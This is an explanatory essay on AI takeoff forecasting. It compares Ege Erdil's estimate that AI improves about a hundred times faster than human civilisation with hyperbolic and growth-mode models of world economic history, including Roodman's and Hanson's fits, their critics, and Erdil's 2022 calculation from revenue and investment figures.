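# Is AI progress faster than human economic growth? Comparing the two rates and what a gap would mean for takeoff

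## What does it mean to ask whether AI is faster than humans?

Forecasters disagree about how quickly the world would change once artificial intelligence (AI) could do most of the work that people do. One way to approach the question is to compare how fast AI has been improving with how fast human civilisation has grown over its history. Ege Erdil did this in 2022 in *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay for Metaculus, a forecasting website. He applied one growth equation to both and concluded that AI is "~ 2 orders of magnitude faster than humans", or roughly a hundred times faster.

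"Faster" here refers to how quickly a whole system improves, not how quickly a model thinks or types. A spelling checker on a twenty-year-old computer works faster than any proofreader, but it is no better at the job than on the day it shipped. David Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that the basic operations of computers run about a million times faster than those of the brain, but Erdil's calculation does not use that ratio. He compares human civilisation, with all its people, tools and knowledge, to the AI industry, with its models and the money people spend on improving them.

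The usual measure of civilisation's size is gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year, and its doubling time is how long it would take to double at that rate. Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, puts GWP in 2019 at $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. Doubling in 19 years means average growth of about 3.7% a year.

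Erdil wanted these quantities to say something about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world. The starting point is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. The idea behind takeoff is a feedback loop, which *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates with a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of building the next AI. A better assistant might do 5% or 50%, an AGI could do all of it, and at each stage the next system arrives sooner.

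People measure takeoff speed in several ways, which can classify the same takeoff differently. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, as summarised by AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Under the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, described in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, counts the time from AI that could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that could do all of them. A two-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition but could be slow or fast by Christiano's, depending on how output grew beforehand. Erdil's essay is closest to Christiano's approach, since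 it also measures change by output.

### Fixed and shrinking doubling times

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while in hyperbolic growth the percentage growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The scale exponent, B, determines how much less. At B = 0.5, close to the value Roodman found for world history, each doubling takes about 0.71 times (1/√2) as long as the last.

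In the table, the first doubling takes 20 years in both imaginary economies. The figures are calculated from the equation in the next part and are not a forecast from any source.

| Doubling | Size afterwards (start = 1) | Exponential: length of this doubling (years) | Hyperbolic, B = 0.5: length of this doubling (years) | Hyperbolic: years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
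| 2nd | 4 | 20 | 14.1 | 34.1 |
| 3rd | 8 | 20 | 10.0 | 44.1 |
| 4th | 16 | 20 | 7.1 | 51.2 |
| 5th | 32 | 20 | 5.0 | 56.2 |
| 6th | 64 | 20 | 3.5 | 59.7 |
| 7th | 128 | 20 | 2.5 | 62.2 |
| 8th | 256 | 20 | 1.8 | 64.0 |

The exponential economy takes 160 years to grow 256-fold, or eight doublings, and the hyperbolic one takes 64. In the hyperbolic economy, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings take a finite total of about 68.3 years, so every doubling after the eighth fits into the next 4.3 years.

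Roodman uses a small worked example to show why a real economy would behave like this. An economy has one unit each of four inputs (labour, capital, skills and technology) and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, much as adding a second copy of the economy would. Doubling technology doubles output again, because everyone can use the same idea at once. Output is now 4. Reinvestment is also four times larger, so over the next generation each input rises by four units, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation. If technology stands still, output instead goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

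The equation goes back to Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who applied it to world population in 1960. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, retells their reasoning. Two populations that each grow exponentially at 2% also grow at 2% when counted together, so exponential growth doesn't require the members to affect one another. Hyperbolic growth does require them to interact, as people do when they copy each other's innovations, and a larger population has more innovations to copy.

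### The equation

Write x for the size of the system and t for time. The equation is

dx/dt = r·x^(1+B)

The left-hand side is the amount x gains per unit of time. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, r·x^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is r at any size, so growth is exponential. If B is 0.5, the growth rate doubles when x quadruples.

The solution is easier to follow through the quantity x^(−B), which gets smaller as x gets larger. Under this equation it falls in a straight line, losing B·r in each unit of time. Starting from an initial size x0, that gives

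x(t) = (x0^(−B) − B·r·t)^(−1/B)

When the bracket reaches zero, x is infinite. This happens at the blow-up time,

x0^(−B) / (B·r)

(The letters vary between authors. Roodman writes s for r, and some later work on AI uses r for the whole exponent, 1+B here.)

The rate constant r sets the speed, and its value depends on the units chosen for time and for x. Measuring time in seconds instead of years, for example, divides r by the number of seconds in a year but doesn't change the shape of the curve. The parameter B has no units and determines how strongly growth accelerates.

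Erdil illustrates this with the world economy in 1 CE, which he assumes was growing at 0.1% a year. If that year's output is one unit and time is measured in thousands of years, r equals 1. The blow-up time is then 1/B thousand years, or 1,000 years at B = 1 and 2,000 years at B = 0.5. Erdil argues that B can hardly be above 1, since the explosion would have come in the Middle Ages. This is only a rough check, because B = 0.5 puts the explosion at about the year 2001, and none happened then either.

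Now suppose the same history had run a thousand times faster, so that the 2,000 years took only two. Measured per year, r would rise from 0.001 to 1. But each doubling would still take 0.71 times as long as the one before it, and, as Erdil says, fitting the equation to the record would give the same B.

The speed gap is AI's rate constant divided by civilisation's, when both use the same units and the same B. A gap of 100 means that AI, at any given size, has a growth rate a hundred times higher than civilisation had at that size. A doubling that took civilisation 20 years would take AI about 73 days.

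The words "at any given size" matter because the rate constant depends on size as well as growth. Suppose an industry is one hundredth the size of the world economy and both grow at 3% a year. At B = 0.5, the industry's rate constant is ten times the economy's, because the equation predicts that something so small should grow at a tenth of the pace. AI revenue is not growing a hundred times as fast as GWP, but this does not refute Erdil, because his claim is about how fast AI would grow if it were as large as the economy. That is a long extrapolation.

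### What the infinity stands for

No economy becomes infinite, so the blow-up time is best read as a date by which the model must already have stopped applying. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke, as the date when population would become infinite. As Roodman notes, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working on such models expects the infinity to happen. A hyperbola can still describe growth well for a limited stretch, before some ceiling or neglected factor takes over, just as an exponential describes the early part of many processes that later level off.

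Ord uses a toy model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, to show how the infinity arises. In the model, computing speed first doubles in two years. If AI systems do the research, they then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the total never exceeds four years. (In the notation above, this is B = 1.) But feedback comes in steps, because someone has to design and manufacture a chip, or train a model, before the improvement can feed into the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and proves that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this is very unlikely in practice. Progress could still speed up enormously, but it would settle into a faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter.

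Ord also shows that a rising growth rate does not establish hyperbolic growth. A quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after is accelerating, but if the pattern continues, it stays finite at every future date. Erdil's comparison is a ratio of two rate constants, which has a clear meaning only if both systems follow the same equation. If AI accelerates along some other curve, the ratio depends on the size at which we measure it.

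Models with a finite blow-up time are still in use. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) starts from recent models of AI that improves its own software and treats the blow-up time as random.

### Why anyone would compare them

Erdil's essay was an entry in Metaculus' *AI Progress Essay Contest*, which ran from February to April 2022 and asked for essays on the medium- and long-term future of AI that drew on the site's forecasts. The contest received more than 20 entries, according to Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest*, and two of the winning essays were Erdil's. The other one dealt with when economic growth might accelerate. Under its preferred model, the world economy would double a median of about ten more times before that happened. That question is separate from whether AI improves faster than civilisation, since AI could improve a hundred times faster and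 still be decades away from AGI.

Nobody has ever observed an AGI takeoff, so forecasters have no reference class, or set of similar past cases, to start from. Erdil's *Hyperbolic takeoff* argues that related evidence exists and that a shared equation can bring it together. Civilisation has improved itself for thousands of years and left a record. AI's record is much shorter, but it includes figures for revenue and investment.

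He also had a reason to expect the two rates to differ. Human hardware is more or less fixed, and making more humans is slow and expensive. A billion dollars will not make the mathematician Terence Tao's brain run twice as fast, but spending it on computing power could enormously speed up any AI system of 2022. An AGI could improve its own design and acquire more processors, both of which take less time than changing a civilisation. This argument gives the direction of the gap but not its size, so Erdil needed numbers.

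Erdil's calculation uses human history both as the baseline for the claim about orders of magnitude and as the source of B, since the AI record is too short to show how strongly growth responds to size. His estimate of takeoff depends on this value of B. He justifies using it for AI by pointing out that B has no units, so it "might be the same" for very different systems that can improve themselves. He is right to say only "might", because speeding up a history leaves B unchanged, but AI differs from human history in more than speed, and the mathematics doesn't require the two to share an exponent.

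If we grant that AI and civilisation share the same equation and the same B, comparing them requires a rate constant for each. The constant for civilisation has to come from estimates of world output going back thousands of years. The constant for AI is harder to get, because people still did nearly all the work of improving AI when Erdil wrote, so he had to infer the rate from what they spent and what the industry earned. The two constants must also use the same units of time and output, or their ratio is meaningless.

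## What growth rate does human history give?

Von Foerster and his two colleagues predicted that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, which is five weeks away as of early October 2026. The world had about 7.6 billion people in 2019, according to Roodman, so the prediction is about to fail. It will fail because people began to have fewer children. Women worldwide had 4.97 on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s.

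Their hyperbola looked convincing in 1960. If we pick a blow-up date and plot population against the years left until then, with both axes logarithmic, the equation becomes a straight line whose slope gives B. Roodman thinks the three authors probably chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the line to 2,000 years of population estimates.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered a fuller explanation of why a larger population should grow faster. As Roodman tells it, Kremer combined two older ideas. One came from Simon Kuznets, who pointed out that a larger population contains more people capable of important discoveries, which everybody else can use. The other was Malthus's idea that, for most of history, better technology produced more people rather than richer ones, because population grew until income per person was back at subsistence. Better farming therefore feeds more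 people, who have more ideas, some of which improve farming again. If each person adds the same percentage to technology on average, the growth rate is proportional to population, which means B = 1. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and estimated B at 1.03 in one regression and 1.22 in another.

Part of this loop no longer works, since richer countries now have fewer children. But they also spend more on research, and growth in world output has slowed much less than population growth. So Roodman fits the equation to gross world product, which he considers a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate.

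### How anyone knows the output of 10,000 BCE

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so Roodman estimates it by multiplying population by income per person. For population he uses Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's historical atlas up to 1400 and the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures from 1500. For income he uses Maddison's estimates for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards, and assumes that people in 10,000 BCE lived at subsistence, which Maddison puts at $400 a year in 1990 dollars. Four million people at $400 each gives a world economy of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE.

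Between those dates he has population figures but no income figures, so he assumes that income rose and fell with population. This assumption fails after the Black Death. Historians think the survivors in Europe became richer, but world income per person in the series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

The population figures are uncertain too. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but researchers copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so the agreement is weak evidence that they are right. McEvedy and Jones, whom Roodman quotes, jokingly admitted that they sometimes "pulled numbers out of the sky." In a Dutch land-use database, the uncertainty is 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Roodman uses these margins to weight the data, so the oldest observations count about a third as much as the newest.

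### Putting chance into the equation

History includes plagues and lucky inventions, and their effects last. A plague that kills a third of the population lowers output in that decade, and under the hyperbolic equation it also slows growth in every later one. Kremer's method ignored this: he added a separate random error to each observation. Roodman instead lets shocks arrive at every moment and feed into later growth:

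dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

Here Y is GWP, and s is his symbol for the rate constant r. The δ term covers steady decay, such as people forgetting skills, and comes out close to zero. In the last term, dW is a tiny random step up or down, and σ sets the size of the steps.

The square root has no basis in economics. Roodman chose it because the substitution X = Y^(−B) then turns the equation into one that finance researchers use for interest rates, which has exact probability formulas. But the square root also makes B govern both the acceleration and the size of the shocks, and he warns that the fit may misjudge how random history was.

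With those formulas, Roodman can estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood. Given output in 1500, the equation yields a probability for every possible output in 1600, and likewise for each later pair of dates. He looks for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the recorded sequence most probable. He tested the method on simulated histories for which he knew the true B. His estimates varied around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method.

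### The estimates

Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of the data. The long versions add three guesses for dates before 10,000 BCE, and each version uses either every year after 1950 or only one year in ten. The last column below is a new calculation, using s·Y^B + δ, of the growth rate that each fit implies for an economy with 2019's output of $73,640 billion.

| Data | s (billions of 1990 dollars, years) | B (standard error) | Median blow-up year, starting from 2019 | Implied growth rate at 2019 size |
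|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 1.49×10⁻⁴ | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 | 4.9% |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.73×10⁻⁴ | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 | 8.5% |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 3.62×10⁻⁴ | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 | 4.4% |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 1.47×10⁻⁴ | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 | 7.1% |

Roodman mildly prefers the last row. He drops the oldest data because language appeared only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and before that a new technique may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants. He thins out the modern data because annual output tends to fall back towards its trend after a good year. This short-run pattern is unrelated to long-run acceleration, but it lowers the estimate of B.

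Starting from 1 million BCE, the model fitted to the full series gives a 97.8% chance that growth never takes off, and it took off in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman allows that humanity may have been very lucky or that the equation may be wrong for that stretch of prehistory, but he thinks the model is surely incomplete. Under the preferred fit, takeoff from 10,000 BCE is almost certain, though its date varies by thousands of years between simulations.

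B is well above zero in all four fits, and a statistical test firmly rejects the hypothesis that growth was exponential throughout. The rate constant s is less stable, differing fivefold between the rows, mostly because a higher B needs a lower s to fit the same data. The growth rates in the last column differ only about twofold. A value of s is therefore only meaningful as "the human rate" alongside the B from the same fit.

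Errors in the ancient data have a fairly small effect on the results. When Roodman scaled the series down, shrinking the oldest figures by almost two thirds and the newest hardly at all, B fell to 0.49 and the median blow-up year was 2050. Scaling it up in the same way gave a B of 0.62 and a median year of 2043.

The blow-up year is more sensitive to recent data. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding another nineteen years of observations moved it sixteen years later, to 2047. With an older output series by the economist Brad DeLong, also stopped in 2000, the median was 2022.

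The answer also depends on what we measure. For population alone, Roodman gets a B of 0.56, almost the same as for output, but a median blow-up year of 2175. For income per person, B is 1.70 and the fit is bad, since the typical simulated history that starts in 10,000 BCE blows up before 6600 BCE. He argues that a one-variable equation suits total output best because total output, unlike an average, can be reinvested.

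### Where the curve misses

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and simulating what came next. With data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 lands at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so the economy grew more than the earlier record suggested. The figures for 1870 and 1913 also land above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included earlier years of industrial growth. The four observations since 1990 all land at low percentiles. If the equation were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. These streaks suggest that the industrial revolution broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the long-run pattern.

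The table shows the same thing in growth rates. The actual rate is the natural logarithm of final over initial output, divided by the number of years. The fitted rate is s·Y^B + δ from the preferred fit, where Y is the geometric mean of initial and final output. Both columns are calculated from Roodman's figures, but he does not publish the rates.

| Period | Actual doubling time (years) | Actual growth (% a year) | Fitted growth (% a year) |
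|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 14,900 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 1,160 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 550 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1–1000 | 1,630 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 1000–1500 | 420 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1500–1820 | 220 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 1820–1913 | 49 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 1913–1950 | 39 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1950–1973 | 14 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 1973–2000 | 22 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 2000–2019 | 19 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

Over twelve thousand years the growth rate rose several hundredfold, and in most periods the fitted curve is within a factor of two of the actual rate. That is impressive for an equation with so few parameters. But the curve is off by a factor of four in the first millennium, and since 1973 it has kept rising while actual growth has been below it. By 2019 the fitted rate was 7.1%, about twice the actual rate.

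A common response is that hyperbolic growth has ended. Income per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and if poorer countries catch up and population growth stops, world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman takes this view seriously but argues that economists can explain acceleration better than they can explain steady growth. Standard growth models produce a constant rate because economists assume that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, for reasons outside the model. When he built a version in which output feeds back into every input, steady growth almost disappeared, and the economy either decayed or exploded. Steady population growth is one possible explanation for steady economic growth, but the American population grew 2.9% a year in the 1820s and 0.7% in the 2010s. He concludes that the past two centuries of steady growth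 could be a pause in the acceleration.

This theoretical point is fair, but weaker than it seems. In Roodman's model, part of any extra output goes into having and supporting more people. Modern families have instead had fewer children as they have grown richer, and his model accounts for this only through a small adjustment whose size he chose arbitrarily.

He thinks the infinities indicate instability. The equation leaves out the time that innovations take to spread, the way people change their behaviour as circumstances change, and the limits of energy and natural resources. To explore the effect of resource limits, he added a stock of resources that regrows by 0.1% a year and that economic activity depletes. At first the slow regrowth helps, and the explosion comes about a thousand years sooner. Then the booming economy uses up the resources and output collapses to zero. This shows that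 an economy can accelerate for millennia without heading for infinity, though he doesn't offer it as a forecast. He concludes more broadly that output might one day spike or plunge, and he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of a spike.

### A few sudden jumps

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes the same history without a hyperbola. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised several times, divides it into growth modes. Each is a long period with a constant doubling time, and each gives way to a faster one. His preferred version has three:

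| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 140-fold |

(The mode before hunting is the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Hanson includes it for reference, since it isn't a form of economic output.)

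He joins two modes x and y with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is plain addition when a = 1. The changeover is sharper when a is larger and very gradual when a is close to zero. He estimates a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for the same land and labour, and at 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which grew up alongside farming and helped it.

This version differs from the data by 1.7% on average, while the best-fitting hyperbola differs by 10% and becomes infinite in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors the modes, which should fit better because they have eight adjustable numbers (a level and a doubling time for each mode, plus two for the transitions) and the hyperbola has three.

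The industrial row needs more caution. World output has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson put the actual doubling time at about 15 years when he wrote, and attributed the difference to a slow transition that was still under way. That implied growth would speed up, but output took 19 years to double after 2000. His simpler version, a sum of four exponentials, has a 15-year doubling time for industry, but growth reaches that rate in two steps, one of about 15-fold and another of about fourfold. So the hundredfold jump from farming to industry depends partly on how we model the transition.

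Hanson estimates that if the jump to a further mode were as large as one of the earlier three, the economy would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. At the slowest of these rates, it would grow more within six years of the new mode's first noticeable effect than in the previous two million years. In the later version, Hanson (2000) repeats that each mode grew a hundred times faster than its predecessor and says this "weakly suggests" another within the next century. Roodman reports that in that version Hanson expects a doubling time of days.

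History supports the forecast only weakly, because the forecast rests on two economic transitions and one biological one. Hanson extrapolated the timing in several ways and got dates from 1963 to 2162. He also refitted the three-mode model to data ending in 1900, and it predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, while actual growth was 37-fold. The refitted model put the industrial transition around 2060, although its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time hardly changed.

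The two descriptions imply different warning signs. On a hyperbola, growth speeds up a little with every increase in size, so decades of visible acceleration come before an explosion. With modes, a new sector can grow at its full speed for some time while it is too small to show up in world output, so growth would look normal until shortly before the change. The recent slowdown is therefore less of a problem for the modes view, although Hanson's own fitted curve doesn't match the slowdown either.

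### Is there a trend before 1500 at all?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts the older part of the record. He traced the population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE in the data behind Kremer's work to a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. He also looked at archaeological datasets, including ones that infer population from radiocarbon dates. Most did not clearly show growth rising with population size, and the best-grounded ones were at least weakly in tension with that pattern. He agrees that growth rose around the industrial revolution, but he thinks the data fit a one-off change at least as well as a trend running back to the first farmers.

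Roodman's main statistical test doesn't address this objection. It rejects a constant growth rate over the whole of history, which Garfinkel also rejects. He proposes instead that growth was slow and irregular for thousands of years, followed by a step up.

An error at the edge of the margin Roodman uses would be enough to remove the earlier acceleration from his series. Output rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $78.4 billion in the year 1, or 0.039% a year, and then to $274 billion in 1500, or 0.083% a year, so growth appears to double. If the figure for the year 1 were 75% higher, which is the edge of that margin, the two rates would be 0.045% and 0.046%. Roodman does not make this calculation, and it leaves the other two figures unchanged. Garfinkel ran a regression on population data up to 1700 and found that B could lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.5, though he puts little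 weight on the result because the data are so poor.

In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures between 1 and 1500 are too noisy to support much. He still preferred continuous acceleration to a series of separate exponentials, because growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are better, and because separate exponentials need more parameters. He also thought that people believe in distinct revolutions largely because of the kind of historical folklore that Garfinkel distrusts elsewhere. The stagnant first millennium is one of the main pieces of evidence against hyperbolic growth, so discarding the early data removes evidence against it as well as evidence for it.

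Roodman also replied, pointing out that Garfinkel mostly tests Kremer's claim that growth is proportional to size (B = 1), whereas any B above zero is enough for acceleration and an eventual blow-up. He objected that nobody can say which description fits better without stating how large and how independent the errors should be. Otherwise any curve fits, because the error term absorbs whatever is left. He granted that growth may well have sped up in episodes, and that all the episodes may be behind us. But he added that this would not make the future safe to predict, since Hanson also assumes episodes but predicts an even faster explosion.

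The first of these replies is correct, but it doesn't make the estimate of B reliable. If we can't distinguish a B of 0.5 from a B of zero using the data before 1500, the value of 0.55 comes largely from the contrast between slow premodern growth and fast modern growth, which a single step up in the growth rate would also produce. There is strong evidence that growth accelerated over the whole period, but much weaker evidence that it followed this particular curve.

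Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes a more modest position, which it calls an ignorance perspective. (Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, where Roodman did this work.) On this view, we may not trust any specific model of why growth increased, but we know that it increased a great deal, so we should give some probability to its happening again. Garfinkel's criticism barely weakens this argument, but the argument doesn't supply the rate constant that Erdil's comparison needs.

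### Productivity that grows by equal amounts

A third group of economists questions whether growth is exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount each year rather than by the roughly constant percentage economists normally assume. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows 2% in the first year but only 1% in the year after it reaches 200. For the distant past, Philippon's model suggests that productivity rose in a series of straight lines, with larger yearly gains in some periods than in others.

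*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares the additive and exponential models by Bayesian estimation, which gives each model a starting probability and updates it on the data. The additive model ends up more probable even when its starting probability is low. Professional forecasters' projections are also closer to the additive model than to the exponential one.

In the growth equation, a constant gain in productivity means dx/dt = r, which is the case B = −1. This is compatible with Roodman's 0.55, which describes world output. Output depends on people and machines as well as productivity, so it can grow by a constant or even rising percentage while productivity grows in a straight line.

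Whether growth can also accelerate depends on how quickly research gets harder. In Roodman's several-input model, the yearly gain in technology A is proportional to A^φ times output. A negative φ means that each advance makes the next one harder. He converts an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, for the United States from 1930 to 2015, into a φ of about −3. At that value, doubling technology cuts the gain from the same research budget to an eighth. Growth in his example economy still explodes unless φ is below −9, because a larger economy can fund much more research. Steady or falling returns to research therefore don't rule out acceleration in this model, but the result again assumes that output feeds back into every input, including population.

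Additive growth is the most pessimistic of the three descriptions of the recent past, because it implies that without more people or capital, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. For earlier centuries, its straight segments look more like Garfinkel's step or Hanson's modes than a hyperbola.

### The human rate under each description

A claim that AI is a hundred times faster than humanity therefore has a different meaning depending on which history we accept.

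| Description | What the human rate is | B |
|---|---|---|
| One hyperbola | s = 1.47×10⁻⁴, which gives 0.16% a year at the size of the economy in the year 1 and 7.1% at its size in 2019 | 0.55 |
| Growth modes | 0.08% a year for farming; 11% for industry if we accept the fitted 6.3-year doubling time, or 3.7% if we use the growth observed since 2000 | 0 within each mode |
| One step up | Below about 0.2% a year on average before 1500, though the data are poor, and 3% to 5% since 1950 | No reliable value |
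| Additive productivity | A constant yearly gain, so no fixed percentage; it covers productivity only | −1 |

Erdil needs a single rate constant that applies to economies of every size, and only the hyperbola provides one. It is also the only growth pattern in which the human record gives a B above zero that he could apply to AI. If growth came in modes or in one step, we can still compare AI's growth with the world economy's current growth, but we lose the reason to expect AI to speed up along the same curve.

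Hanson's growth modes make the size of the gap less surprising. If human growth followed a single smooth curve, a system that grows a hundred times faster than humanity at the same size would have no precedent. In Hanson's account, it would be the next in a series of jumps, after one of about 250-fold to farming and one of about 140-fold to industry. The jump to industry shrinks to about 48-fold if we replace his 6.3-year doubling time with the 19 years that the world economy's most recent doubling took.

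## How is a matching rate for AI estimated?

Erdil had no record of AI improving itself, so he measured how much AI output grew for what people spent improving it. He then assumed AI systems would get the same return once they took over the work.

### From spending to growth

In Erdil's Metaculus essay, x is the output that AI systems generate in a year, and f is the amount people spend in a year on making them better. Both are fractions of GWP. While people do the research, he writes

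dx/dt = r·f^(1+B)

This is the same growth equation with f in place of x on the right-hand side, so AI's own output does not affect how fast AI improves. If spending stayed flat, AI output would rise by the same amount every year. At B = 0.5, doubling spending makes the yearly gain about 2.8 times larger.

When AI can replace human researchers, its output joins the resources available for further improvement:

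dx/dt = r·(x + f)^(1+B)

Growth now leads to more growth. Erdil uses the same r in both equations, which is why he can use figures from 2022 to draw conclusions about a world with AGI. But he can't use them to test whether a dollar's worth of AI output will improve AI as much as a dollar of human spending does.

The first equation also assumes that human effort is the main limit on progress. Erdil extends this to chips, which he thinks are scarce largely because making them takes so many people along the supply chain. One reader objected that labour is only 20–30% of the cost of a modern chip factory, but accepted Erdil's answer that an input can be a small share of costs and still set the limit. In the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics, output is labour^a × capital^(1−a), and labour's share of costs stays at a however many machines there are. If the number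 of workers is fixed, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, until eventually the factory produces only enough to replace the machines that wear out.

Erdil takes B = 0.5 from Roodman's work. That leaves r as the only unknown in the first equation, so r equals the yearly gain in AI output divided by f^1.5. A different B would change r considerably.

### The 2022 calculation

Erdil uses revenue as his measure of AI output. GWP was about $100 trillion, which makes the conversion easy.

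| Step | Dollars | As a fraction of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue in 2021 | 50 billion | 5×10⁻⁴ |
| AI revenue in 2022 | 60 billion | 6×10⁻⁴ |
| Gain over the year, dx/dt | 10 billion | 10⁻⁴ |
| Investment in 2021, f | 100 billion | 10⁻³ |
| f^1.5 | – | 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3.2×10⁻⁵ |
| r = 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁴·⁵ | – | √10, or about 3.2 per year |

He rounds this to 3, and sets it against a human value of about 0.05 in the same units.

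An r of 3 means that if people could spend all of GWP on improving AI, AI's output would rise by three times GWP within a year. Actual spending was a thousandth of GWP, so the estimate extrapolates the equation to spending a thousand times higher, with no observations in between.

Erdil calls the rate parameter "the slippery part" of the model. One reason it is uncertain is that his $60 billion revenue figure was a forecast when he used it. The figure comes from the research firm Gartner, which estimated AI software sales at $51 billion in 2021, up 14.1%, and forecast $62 billion for 2022.

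Investment is harder to estimate. Tortoise Intelligence, a research company, put "total AI investment" at $36 billion in 2020 and $77.5 billion in 2021. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that investors put more than $75 billion into AI start-ups alone in 2020, more than twice Tortoise's total for that year. Erdil chose a figure of $100 billion for 2021. Tortoise's 2021 figure would have given an r of 4.6. Because f is raised to the power 1.5, a twofold difference in the investment estimate changes r by a factor of nearly three.

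Erdil also looked at large AI models by themselves. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that the full cost of developing one was 10 to 100 times the cost of its final training run. Erdil combined this with a list of recent models and guessed that developers spent $1 billion to $10 billion on training them in 2021. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Cotra's multiplier implied a cost of $100 million to $1 billion. Forecasters on Metaculus expected the GPT line to earn $1 billion over four or five years, or roughly $200 million a year. Erdil inferred that AI models brought in somewhat less each year than they cost.

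### Gwern's objection to the GPT-3 costs

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that the cost figures given for GPT-3 were far too high. He said OpenAI did not have a billion dollars to spend on GPT-3, because Microsoft's billion-dollar investment came later. He recalled Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, putting the total at about $20 million, at a time when outsiders were estimating $10 million for the final training run.

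Gwern thought Cotra's multiplier fit an older practice of training a full-sized system and then retraining it from scratch. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained many tiny models, used them to predict how performance would improve with size, and then did one large run that took about 90% of the computing. Gwern suggested multiplying the large run's cost by two or three instead of 10 to 100, which would mean AI models earned substantially more than they cost.

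Erdil said he had asked many people about these estimates and none had told him they were off. He did think $20 million sounded too low, because it would pay a hundred people working on GPT-3 at $200 an hour for only about 120 days each, with nothing left for computing. He added that an error of a factor of three would make little difference to his argument.

Gwern was probably right about GPT-3, but Erdil calculated r from the $100 billion for the whole field, not from GPT-3's cost. Had he based the estimate on GPT-3 alone, cutting its cost from $1 billion to $20 million would have raised r about 350-fold. He preferred the wider figure because he thought a project benefits from the scale of the field around it, even if it accounts for a small part of the spending. He conceded that his numbers covered very general notions of AI and did not represent the research frontier. He wanted a spreadsheet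 of every large model with its costs and revenue, but could not find one.

### Repeating it with AI software sales

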